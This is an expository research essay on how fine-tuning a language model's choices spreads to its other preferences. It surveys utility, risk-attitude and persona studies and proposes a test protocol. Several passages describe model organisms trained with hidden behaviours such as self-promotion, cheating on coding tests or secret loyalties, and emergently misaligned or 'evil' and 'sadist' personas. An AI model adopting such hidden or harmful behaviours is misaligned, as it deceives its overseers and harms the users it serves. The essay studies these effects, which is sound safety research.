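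Ji's second experiment shows how a change spreads from edited comparisons to others in a model designed with a shared scale. The model reads descriptions of two workshops and scores each one by adding the number of people it helps to a weight for any commitment to run it. The learned weights were about 12.04 for an ordinary promise and 24.07 for a formal pledge. Ji lowered them to 2.5 and 4.5, so that a workshop with no commitment should win if it helps at least three more people than one with an ordinary promise, or at least five more than one with a formal pledge.

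Across six versions of the model, the choices switched in 100% of the cases that called for breaking an ordinary promise and in 83.3% of those that called for breaking a pledge. In every failure, the model had misread the number of people. When Ji changed only the weight for ordinary promises, choices between a pledged workshop and an unpromised one stayed the same, as the scoring rule requires.

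The two edits together also changed a comparison that Ji hadn't targeted. Before the edits, a pledge scored the same as a promise to help about 12 more people, but afterwards the difference was exactly two people. A pledge to help three people and a promise to help five now both score 7.5. The model picks the first option when scores tie, so in 36 comparisons of this kind its choice now depends on the order of the options.

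Because of the shared scale, a researcher who knew only the two edits could have predicted these ties precisely. But the scale already existed, and Ji changed its weights by hand. With a language model, the researcher would have to train it on answers, then test whether a shared scale extends the change to other pairs.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the closest successor to utility control, sets a more precise target. It uses a formula with a preset parameter, instead of votes, to determine how strongly each of two models should prefer one investment portfolio to another.

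## Training a target risk attitude and testing new menus

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster trained a model towards preferences that depend on a single number representing its attitude to risk. The model chose between imaginary investments, each described only by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. Because the model had only these two facts to weigh, a target value for the number predicts the choice between any two investments, including pairs that never appeared in training.

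If r is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, the value of an asset is

V = r − β(r² + σ²).

The parameter β measures risk aversion. When β is zero, only the return matters, and as β rises, the model should give up more return to avoid risk. The log-odds of choosing A over B are g(V_A − V_B), where V_A and V_B are the values of the two options. A larger gain g makes the model more likely to choose the option with the higher value.

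Suppose asset A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and asset B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 40%. The bracketed term is 125 for A and 1,700 for B, so B's return is 5 points higher but its penalty is larger by 1,575β. The two assets are equally good at β = 5/1,575, or about 0.0032. The model should choose B below that value and A above it. Lowering β from 0.0045 to 0.0001 therefore switches the choice from A to B, and it also reverses every other choice where the two options are equally good at a β between those values.

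This is a change in the weight of one attribute, risk. A researcher can calculate both g and β from the log-odds on two suitable menus, so in principle they could retrain two choices and predict all the others.

### Risk preferences before training

Buchanan and Foster first tested 12 models they hadn't retrained. All 12 consistently favoured an asset with a higher return and lower risk over one worse on both counts, which the paper calls monotonicity. All 12 also passed a test of continuity, moving from rejecting an asset to indifference to choosing it as the asset improved step by step. At least 95% of the triples that could reveal a preference cycle were consistent in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, where 86% were.

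The strength of these preferences was less orderly. When both labels described the same asset, most models put nearly all their probability on one label. The researchers also counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two assets swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one asset was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two assets were about equally good. A bonus for one position, added to a real difference in value, would produce this pattern.

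Another problem was that the models' odds of choosing A over B changed when the researchers added a third asset that was worse than both. In the worked example, this could be an asset with a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 45%. Nobody who likes return and dislikes risk would pick it, so it shouldn't affect the odds between A and B. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On an index where 1 means the odds stay the same, the models scored between 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). The extra asset changed Gemma's odds by a factor of about 15 and Llama's by a factor of about 1.2.

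However, the index scores indecisive models too favorably. Llama had the best score of all, but its gain was only 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma, so it had little preference to disturb. Dividing the shift in log-odds by the gain converts the shift to points of expected return. By this rough calculation, the irrelevant asset had the same effect as a change of about 1.8 points for Gemma and about 4 for Llama.

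If the gain and each asset's value were fixed, adding a third asset couldn't change the gap between the first two. In human experiments, odds might shift because of random noise, but Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the open-weight models directly, so the gap itself must have changed. A longer menu may lower the gain, making the model less decisive, which would shrink every gap in proportion and leave the ranking intact. Alternatively, the third asset may change how much the model values the other two. They found that the ranking was more stable than the strength of preference, which fits a change in gain, but their index measures only the size of each shift, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

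This problem doesn't affect the propagation ratio because the ratio compares only two-option questions. But the result shows that the strength of a preference depends partly on the question, so researchers shouldn't compare gaps from menus of different sizes.

One parameter also describes these models less completely than the main results suggest. For their main estimates, Buchanan and Foster chose menus with large, varied differences in return and risk. The formula explained 98% of the variation in Gemma 4's log-odds on those menus, but 69% on randomly drawn ones. The estimate of β barely changed.

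### Two targets for Llama

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B twice, once towards β = 0.0001 (nearly indifferent to risk) and once towards β = 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the log-odds that the target β implied and penalised the model for missing them. The targets therefore specified the strength of each preference as well as its direction, as in utility control.

| Measure | Before training | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
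|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Gain g | 0.039 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Variation in log-odds explained | 89% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Consistent triples | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Equal treatment of identical assets (1 = perfect) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (1 = perfect) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Both models came very close to their targets, missing by a tiny fraction of the distance that β moved. The paper reports that each target falls within the 95% confidence interval of the estimate, but the intervals calculated from its standard errors are about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, so both targets are just outside. A more important limitation is that both targets were below the starting value, so the experiment didn't test whether training could make the model more cautious.

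Buchanan and Foster state that they kept the test menus out of training, and memory can't explain the result, because the training data included only about 6,000 to 9,000 of the roughly one million pairs possible on its grid of returns and risks. But the test assets had returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, which fall within the training ranges of 2% to 26% and 10% to 80%. The model therefore only had to fill gaps between examples of the same kind of question.

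Much of the improvement in consistency also came from training for it directly. Besides the penalty for missing the target log-odds, the loss penalised cycles, unequal treatment of identical assets, and changes in the odds between two assets when a bad third one was added. An earlier version of the training with a simpler objective reached both values of β just as well, but its scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives were only 0.59 and 0.36. A model can follow a scale almost perfectly when it chooses between two assets and still depart from it when a third is added. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added penalties.

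### A formula or a scale

These results are good evidence that the model learned a rule over attributes. One parameter almost completely explains its log-odds on new menus, which wouldn't have happened if the model had only learned a separate answer to each training menu.

It is much less clear whether training adjusted a scale that the model already had. Before training, the model was close to indifferent, and its fitted values imply that it would choose the safer asset in the worked example about 59% of the time. After training, it would choose the safer asset 83% of the time with the higher target, and the riskier one 99% of the time with the lower target. The gain rose by a factor of about 19 in one case and 26 in the other, so training changed much more than the weight on risk.

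The starting weight, β, also depended on layout. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a compact table, the untrained model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, almost as large a change as fine-tuning towards the lower target produced. They report these rewordings only for models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the new attitude would persist if the layout changed.

This kind of rule is unusually easy to learn because each prompt gives both of the formula's inputs as numbers, and the training data includes thousands of examples of its output. The model can calculate each asset's value from the prompt without having stored one. Options such as a kayak and a parrot don't come with these numbers, so to compare them on a shared scale, the model has to use values it already associates with their descriptions. Success with assets is therefore only weak evidence about how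 the effects of retraining would spread among such options.

### The same utility in a different game

A stricter test is whether a model applies the same utility function in a different situation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other responded. In these games, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The team trained a selfish model to maximise its own expected points, and a moral model to give half the weight to its own points and half to what it would earn if its opponent followed the same strategy. Each model was trained on 400 examples with different payoffs, and the answers included the calculation.

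The models learned the trained game fairly well. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the first player had cooperated. After training, the selfish model never did so, and the moral model did so 89% of the time. But the selfish model still cooperated whenever it moved first, even though this was often the wrong choice given its stated expectations about the other player.

The team then tried two games that weren't in the training data. In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which grows, and the other decides whether to return a share or keep everything. A purely selfish player would always keep everything, but the model trained to be selfish returned a share 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get very little. A selfish player would accept any offer that beats rejection. Training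 towards selfishness made GPT-4o less selfish on this measure, cutting its acceptance of unequal offers from 92% to 56%. The trained model always rejected the offer when accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting was worth 10.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to all three games together. The moral model's weight on the moral term was 0.41, against a target of 0.5. The selfish model's weight rose from 0.05 before training to 0.17, although its target was zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that their data may not be enough to estimate this weight well, and that 400 training examples may have been too few. But the models' individual choices are consistent with the estimates. The rule transferred better to new payoffs in a familiar game than to unfamiliar games, even though all the games used numbers.

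The selfish model's answers about self-driving cars fit its utility no better. In a scenario where it rode with a relative, it rated its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at all costs at 0 out of 100, though a selfish passenger should want that car. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's earlier safety training may have overridden the new preference. If so, the fine-tuning added a rule that applies in some settings, while the old preferences still determine the model's answers in others.

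### From small stakes to large ones

A risk attitude that a model learns from small sums may not hold for large ones. Even without such training, a model's risk attitude often depends on the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, the share of a gamble's average payout that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

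A single utility function for money can produce a rising premium, because many such functions imply more caution about larger sums. But because the premium rises, a researcher can't predict choices at high stakes from a measurement at low stakes without knowing the function's shape. Choices may also depend on how a question describes risk. Buchanan and Foster found that Qwen3 8B was clearly risk-averse about portfolios, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

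*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Zhang and colleagues trained models to avoid risk in low-stakes choices. This risk aversion partly carried over to much larger sums. The target was the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. An agent with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 about as much as a sure $38, but would choose a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

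Above several hundred dollars this curve is almost flat, which makes questions with large stakes easier than they look. In one test question, the first option is an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second is a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. Under the target utility, the two wins are worth almost the same, so the first option is correct because it has the smaller chance of loss. A model could find it by comparing 14% with 22% and ignoring the dollar amounts. Models that are too cautious would get other questions wrong, but a correct answer at high stakes is weak evidence that the model has learned the curve.

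Dhoot and colleagues compared Zhang and colleagues' training with a method based on describing a character. They put statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to respond the same way without seeing the statements. The training situations were open-ended and excluded two-option menus with numerical probabilities, so the format of the usual test questions was new to the trained model.

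They also changed the format of the test, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or asking the model to divide a budget freely. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time across these variants, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on numerical menus. This comparison favours character training because it uses the best of 12 character-trained versions. On two Gemma models, training on menus did as well as character training or better.

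Without a list of options to choose from, models trained on numerical menus often copied the layout of their training answers and then put the whole budget into the gamble. They had been trained to avoid risk, so this would make sense if part of what they learned was a procedure for reading menus. The Gemma models with character training applied their caution strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weaker effect on lives and users' money may be appropriate, since the character description concerned resources under the model's own control.

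### Models that describe their own risk attitude

Training on choices can also change how a model describes itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking", although nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

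In a follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, which would be hard to explain if training had taught them only separate answers. But because the weights were random, the models must have learned them during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that they had a scale beforehand.

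A model might describe its risk attitude correctly without inspecting its own internal workings, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that such reports require access to them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the smallest possible LoRA correction is enough to produce accurate self-descriptions, and that adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations reproduces the full effect. If one vector makes both risky choices and the words "risk-seeking" more likely, the model can describe itself correctly without introspection. That vector might represent a lower weight on risk, or it might make the model write as a character who likes to gamble. Either would lead the model to call itself risk-seeking.

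## Shifts in untrained preferences that come from damage or a change of persona

Fine-tuning a model to choose the parrot over the kayak could change thousands of its other choices without updating the value it assigns to either option. The training might damage the model and weaken its preferences generally, or it might lead the model to answer as a different character. Either would change preferences in disjoint pairs, which contain neither trained option, as well as in linked pairs, which contain one. With 500 options and one trained pair, 996 pairs are linked and 123,753 are disjoint, so nearly all the changes would be in disjoint pairs.

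### Measuring the strength of preferences

Researchers measure a general weakening with μ-decisiveness, the average strength of a model's fitted preferences. If P is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y, then

μ-decisiveness = mean of |2P − 1| over all pairs.

A pair contributes 0 if the model is indifferent (P = 0.5) and 1 if it is certain. Papers often multiply the result by 100. In the example with the kayak, mug, parrot and goldfish, μ-decisiveness is 0.43 before training, and halving every z-gap would lower it to 0.23.

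Because P comes from the fitted utilities, a low μ-decisiveness doesn't always mean that each answer has become less certain. Suppose a model always chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The best-fitting utilities for these three options are equal, so μ-decisiveness is zero even though the model makes the same choice every time it sees a given pair. A stronger bias toward answering "A" would also lower the score, because averaging over both orders of a pair makes those answers count as a tie.

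### Models that lose decisiveness in training

To study unwanted traits such as secret loyalties, researchers often train a model to have the trait and call the result a model organism. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, measured μ-decisiveness in three collections of these models: models that play characters, such as a poetic or a mathematical one; models with hidden behaviours, from AuditBench; and models trained on narrowly harmful data. Almost every model scored well below the model it was made from.

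The note gives other evidence of damage. The retrained models followed instructions less well and predicted ordinary web text less accurately, although most still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some also repeated their training data unprompted. Of 18,584 replies from one group of AuditBench models, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or company from the training documents.

A commenter objected that most of this evidence is weak. The commenter argued that accuracy on web text is a poor measure of a chatbot's quality, and that the losses on MMLU were very small except in models such as the humorous and poetic ones, which one wouldn't expect to answer exam questions straightforwardly. They said the same of following precise instructions. One of AuditBench's developers added that the broken reasoning the note found in some models probably came from a change in the chat format.

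The commenter conceded that μ-decisiveness "maybe points at something real". But a similar objection applies to it. One of the characters is nonchalant and should care less about most choices, so weak preferences could be the intended trait in that model. This explanation works less well for models with hidden behaviours, since an AI that promotes itself has no obvious reason to become indifferent between other outcomes.

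*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives more precise figures for AuditBench-style models. The researchers trained each model on about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI with one of four unusual habits, such as promoting itself or cheating on coding tests, then measured its preferences over 500 items. On average, μ-decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to about 41.6 for Llama-3.3-70B.

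The same paper tests a less damaging method called grafting. Developers train a base model to continue text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on the synthetic documents. In grafting, they train the base model on the documents instead and add the resulting weight changes to the assistant's weights. Grafting left μ-decisiveness at 44.5 for Qwen and 73.3 for Llama.

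Grafted models also showed the trained habit less strongly, especially the Llama models, so their preferences may have weakened less partly because they learned less. A further experiment addresses this by teaching Qwen3-14B five false claims with each method. When the two methods had produced about the same level of belief, μ-decisiveness was 33.1 after ordinary training and 60.1 after grafting, compared with 65.3 in the original model. This suggests that most of the weakening was a side effect of how ordinary training changed the weights, rather than a result of what the model learned.

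Training on a few forced-choice pairs is a much smaller intervention than training on 13 million tokens of documents, so it may weaken preferences much less. It can also make them far stronger, as it did when Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on investments.

### How weakening can look like propagation

Suppose that in the four-option example, training gives the model a new answer about the parrot and the kayak and, as a side effect, halves every other z-gap. The parrot's z-gap over the mug moves from −0.354 to −0.177, and the kayak's moves from 0.354 to 0.177. The difference between these gaps shifts by 0.354, a quarter of the 1.414 shift on the trained pair. The propagation ratio is therefore 0.25, even though nothing the model learned about the trained pair has carried over to the other pairs. The ratio is the same with the goldfish as the third option instead of the mug.

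Yet no untrained preference has reversed, so the model's choices form the same cycle as after a purely local change.

More generally, suppose that training reverses a preference without changing its strength, and multiplies every other z-gap by k. The apparent propagation ratio is then

(1 − k)/2.

If every untrained preference disappears, k is 0 and the ratio is 0.5. If training doubles the other gaps, the ratio is −0.5, which could hide real propagation. When a researcher strengthens an existing preference instead of reversing it, a general weakening makes the ratio too low rather than too high.

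The published drops in μ-decisiveness give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If utilities follow a normal distribution and all options have the same noise, μ-decisiveness equals (2/π)·arctan(s), where s is the standard deviation of the utilities divided by that of the noise. The estimates of k in the table come from this formula, and the apparent ratios for a reversed preference are calculated from those estimates. The last two columns are illustrations rather than measurements, and they assume that all gaps shrink by the same factor.

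| Model and method | μ-decisiveness before | μ-decisiveness after | Estimated k | Apparent propagation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary training | 65.3 | 33.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafting | 65.3 | 44.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary training | 84.8 | 41.6 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafting | 84.8 | 73.3 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Even the gentler method would create about the same false impression as in the worked example. Damage as large as that from Llama's ordinary training would make it look as if a shared scale had transferred two fifths of the trained change to the untrained preferences. Awasthi and colleagues' lower bound on spillover can't correct for this, because it ignores the direction of each change.

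### Personas with different utilities

Weakening preferences brings them closer to indifference, whereas a change of persona can reverse them. A persona is a character that a language model plays when it writes. A chatbot's default persona is the helpful assistant its developers trained, but a short instruction can often bring out another.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted separate utilities for seven personas of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. Besides the default assistant, they include a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil character named Damien Kross, each described in a paragraph of the prompt. The researchers measured how each persona ranked tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. Correlations between two personas' utilities ranged from −0.27, for the slacker and the evil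 character, to 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist.

If we again assume that utilities are normally distributed, two personas with a correlation of 0.51 disagree on roughly a third of all pairwise choices. The assistant and the evil character, whose correlation is about −0.15, disagree on 55%. Random measurement error explains little of this disagreement, because measuring the assistant again with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" produced utilities that correlated at 0.975 with the originals.

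The researchers chose personas for their different tastes, however, so 0.51 isn't a limit on how similar two personas can be. They treated two personas as redundant if their correlation was above 0.75. A poet and Aura, a character who believes it has subjective experience, had a correlation of 0.79, and only Aura is in the final set. A change of persona during fine-tuning could be much subtler than a switch from the assistant to Damien Kross.

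Personas with different values may still choose by a similar process. In Gemma, the activation direction described earlier predicted the assistant's utilities for new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. The researchers also shifted the activations for one task along this direction and those for the other task the opposite way. The assistant's probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on which way they shifted it. For the other personas, the same shifts moved this probability from about 5% to 95% on average. The direction also predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though that character's preferences tend to oppose the assistant's.

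Pushing along the direction worked well only in Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a corresponding direction predicted utilities even better, but pushing along it didn't change choices as much.

### A new persona in the four-option example

If training turned the model into a contrarian that reversed every preference, the kayak, mug, parrot and goldfish would be worth −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table compares this reversal with the weakening described above.

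| Choice | Before training | Other z-gaps halve | Every preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot over kayak (trained) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Parrot over mug (linked) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Kayak over mug (linked) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Parrot over goldfish (linked) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Kayak over goldfish (linked) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Mug over goldfish (disjoint) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
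| Propagation ratio | – | 0.25 | 1 |

The contrarian persona gives a ratio of exactly 1, the same as if training had updated the values of the parrot and the kayak. Any persona would also give a ratio of 1 if its choices fit one scale with the same noise as before, because the triangle identity would hold both before and after training. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether training revised two values or replaced all of them.

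The utilities of Gemma's contrarian persona correlate positively with the assistant's, so the contrarian doesn't simply reverse the assistant's preferences. Only the evil persona's utilities correlate negatively with the assistant's.

### Personas that come from fine-tuning

These personas came from prompts, but narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's default persona. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which harmful answers spread from one field to others. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code.

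*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in three families of models, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, was enough to cause it. The models reached 99% coherence, compared with 67% in earlier work, so their harmful answers were not just garbled output. But coherent writing doesn't guarantee coherent preferences, since Arcadia Alignment found that emergently misaligned models of many sizes had lost μ-decisiveness.

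How often the harmful answers appear depends on the test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* trained Qwen3-14B on two of Turner and colleagues' datasets and found harmful answers in 15.0% of replies after training on bad medical advice and 17.0% after risky financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used more varied questions and found rates of 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice.

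The second of these papers also measured something closer to a pairwise preference. For each of ten questions, it paired an aligned reply with a misaligned one and calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the misaligned reply relative to the aligned one. The relative probability rose for nine of the ten pairs in every model, and the average shift was nearly identical after medical (0.290), financial (0.296) and sports (0.290) training. This fits the idea that all three kinds of training brought out much the same character, but the evidence is limited because there were only ten pairs and the replies came from the medical model.

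Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for that character inside four open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features. Training on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. It weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Adjusting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models without harmful training, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rates close to normal. This is stronger evidence for the persona explanation than the reply pairs, because changing the features changed the behaviour.

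"Weird generalization" covers emergent misalignment and other cases, harmful or not, in which narrow training has surprising effects elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to adopt a persona in one domain, such as medical advice, and measured how often it appeared in others. It converted these rates in the same way that a z-gap converts a choice probability. Across four pairs of domains, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) appeared almost as often in the new domain as in the trained one. An unsafe persona spread more strongly when training changed only the earlier layers of the network than when it changed deeper ones.

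*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that if earlier training has changed a model's default persona, later fine-tuning has broader effects. The same few trained pairs might therefore change one model's persona but not another's.

It isn't clear that training on a few answers of "A" or "B" would change a persona at all. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents with harmful content didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. They concluded that the structure or wording of the replies matters. A single letter has very little structure or wording, so forced-choice training may be safer than training on long replies. However, Betley and colleagues' models called themselves risk-seeking after training on risky decisions, so a consistent pattern of choices might be enough to change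 a persona.

### Consistent choices without an updated value

If a model's new choices after fine-tuning fit one scale, that is evidence against the model using a separate rule for each pair of options. Changing one such rule wouldn't rearrange thousands of other choices into a new order that one set of values can describe. The simplest explanation is that each persona has something like its own scale, and that training changed which one the model uses. Gemma's results support this explanation, because a single direction affects the choices of personas with very different preferences.

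However, a broad rule could also produce a fairly consistent order. A persona that always picked the more harmful task would rank harmful tasks above harmless ones without having a value for each task. The new choices would be good evidence of a scale only if they were also consistent among the harmless tasks.

Even then, the result wouldn't show that training had changed how much the model values the parrot. The model may already have been able to answer as a character who likes parrots, and training may only have made that character the default. In that case, the assistant's values would be unchanged, and a prompt that restored the assistant persona might also restore its preference for the kayak.

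One experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* suggests that emergent misalignment works somewhat like this. The researchers trained Qwen's base model on bad medical advice and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. At normal strength, the changes made only 0.13% of the assistant's replies misaligned, but at three times that strength, 15.8% were misaligned, about the same as after ordinary training. The researchers infer that the base model already has what it needs to generalize from bad medical advice to other subjects. That may include a suitable persona, though the experiment doesn't identify one.

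*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* suggests a different explanation, that fine-tuning gave a model new preferences that it represents at least partly differently from its old ones. The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples until it behaved like a sadist, choosing the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Its scores on knowledge and maths tests stayed within about a point of the original's. But the direction that predicted the assistant's utilities had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's direction had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. If training had only moved tasks along the assistant's direction, the first correlation should have been much higher.

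However, the sadist's preferences were harder to predict even with its own direction, which lowers both correlations somewhat. The strong transfer between personas also came mainly from Gemma, a smaller model whose personas were created with prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose personas were created by fine-tuning, the assistant's direction carried over to some extent. It predicted a misaligned character's utilities with a correlation of 0.25, although those utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's. So it's still unclear how much a fine-tuned persona shares with the assistant it replaces.

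### When one persona doesn't explain every answer

A retrained model may not have a single new persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, then tested the resulting models' behaviour and asked them about themselves. Their tests included a choice between two descriptions of AI systems. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others still identified as aligned AI systems. Those models' forced choices about outcomes might match their harmful behaviour, their aligned self-description or neither.

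*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may cause both a change of persona and damage, shifting the assistant towards a darker character and weakening the model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, some untrained preferences could reverse while others fade, and no single factor k would describe the result.

A model that changes persona only some of the time can look damaged. Emergently misaligned models give harmful answers in only about 15% to 35% of replies in the tests above, which may mean that they switch between characters from one answer to the next. Suppose the model in the four-option example answers as the assistant three times out of four and as the perfect contrarian the rest of the time. It then chooses the kayak over the mug 57% of the time, the mug over the goldfish 63% and the kayak over the goldfish 68%.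 Damage that halved every z-gap would give almost the same results, with 57%, 64% and 70%. μ-decisiveness falls by about half in both cases, even though the assistant and the contrarian each have preferences as strong as the original model's.

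## Designing a test that separates a shared scale from its rivals

Fine-tuning can damage a model or change its persona, and either effect can look like a revised value, so a convincing test has to include both as comparisons. The proposed protocol is to train separate copies of one model in different ways and measure the same choices in each. It does not describe a published experiment, and its worked numbers are illustrative.

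### Retraining a few pairs

With 52 options, there are 1,326 pairs, few enough for a researcher to measure every one in both orders and several wordings. Training on any one pair leaves 100 linked pairs, which contain one of the trained options, and 1,225 disjoint pairs, which contain neither. Mazeika and colleagues saved effort by concentrating on pairs with nearly equal utilities. That shortcut would be a problem here because training changes which pairs are nearly equal, so the measurements before and after would cover different pairs.

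The third options should include some that resemble the trained options and some that don't. If the set contained only vehicles and animals, a rule about those two categories would look like a shared scale.

The researcher then picks perhaps ten pairs to train, five with options that are close in fitted utility and five with options that are far apart. Reversing a close pair takes only a small change, so training is less likely to damage the model or alter its persona. But few options lie between the two, so few untrained preferences have to reverse. A far pair is riskier to train but can give a clearer result. If 30 options lie between the kayak and the parrot, a shared scale requires at least 30 linked preferences to reverse.

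If close and far pairs are equally noisy, a shared scale also predicts the same propagation ratio for both groups. A high ratio for close pairs and a low one for far pairs would suggest that the model stores large contradictions of its old values as exceptions.

The researcher trains a fresh copy of the model on each pair, because training on many pairs at once could teach the model a scale. The training presents the options in both orders and several wordings, aims for a fixed probability such as 76%, and leaves other wordings for the measurements. The propagation ratio divides the shift implied by the linked pairs by the trained pair's own shift, and both should be measured in the new wordings. Suppose the trained pair's z-gap shifts by 1.4 in the trained wordings but only 0.5 in the new ones, and the linked pairs, asked in the new wordings, imply a shift of 0.5. Dividing by 1.4 gives a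 ratio of 0.36, which looks like weak propagation. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1, which means the change is fully consistent in the new wordings, although its size depends on the wording.

After training, the researcher asks all the questions again, calculates the ratio for each third option, and counts reversals among linked and disjoint pairs separately. Some choices near 50% will flip by chance. The researcher can measure how often this happens by asking the untrained model all the same questions twice.

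With ten trained pairs, two kinds of third option and several measures, someone could probably find a combination that favours either hypothesis. The researcher should therefore write down the predictions before training:

- **Shared scale:** the ratio is well above what damage would produce, for related and unrelated third options alike, and linked preferences reverse for most of the options in between.
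- **A rule for one pair:** the ratio is close to zero for both kinds of third option, even though the trained answer carries over to new wordings.
- **A rule for a kind of question:** the ratio is high for related third options and close to zero for unrelated ones.
- **A new persona:** preferences reverse about as often in disjoint pairs as in linked ones.

Changing how much weight a model gives an attribute also reverses its preferences in disjoint pairs. To distinguish this change from a new persona, the researcher has to name the attribute in advance and predict which disjoint pairs will change. If training made the model value animals more, its preference should shift toward the goldfish over the mug, but not toward the mug over the kayak.

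### Controls for damage, answer habits and dense training

To measure damage, the researcher trains another copy on random answers for the same number of steps. This control should use options from outside the set of 52, with a coin flip deciding the answer for each pair. Random answers to the question about the kayak and the parrot would train the model towards indifference between the two, and a shared scale would carry that change to other pairs. If the control leaves the other z-gaps at 90% of their original size, weakening alone would produce a ratio of about 0.05 when the main training reverses a preference.

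A second check is worthwhile because the damage may depend on which answers the model learns. The researcher can train one copy of the model to reverse a preference and another to strengthen it by the same amount. In the four-option example, the probability of choosing the parrot over the kayak starts at 0.24. The first copy learns to choose the parrot with probability 0.76 and the second with probability 0.02, which are z-shifts of 1.414 in opposite directions. If all the other z-gaps halve in both copies, the apparent ratios are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero. Real propagation has the same sign in both copies, so averaging doesn't cancel it, although weakening still shrinks it. The check works best when the model's preference between the two options starts out weak, because neither copy then has to learn a near-certain choice.

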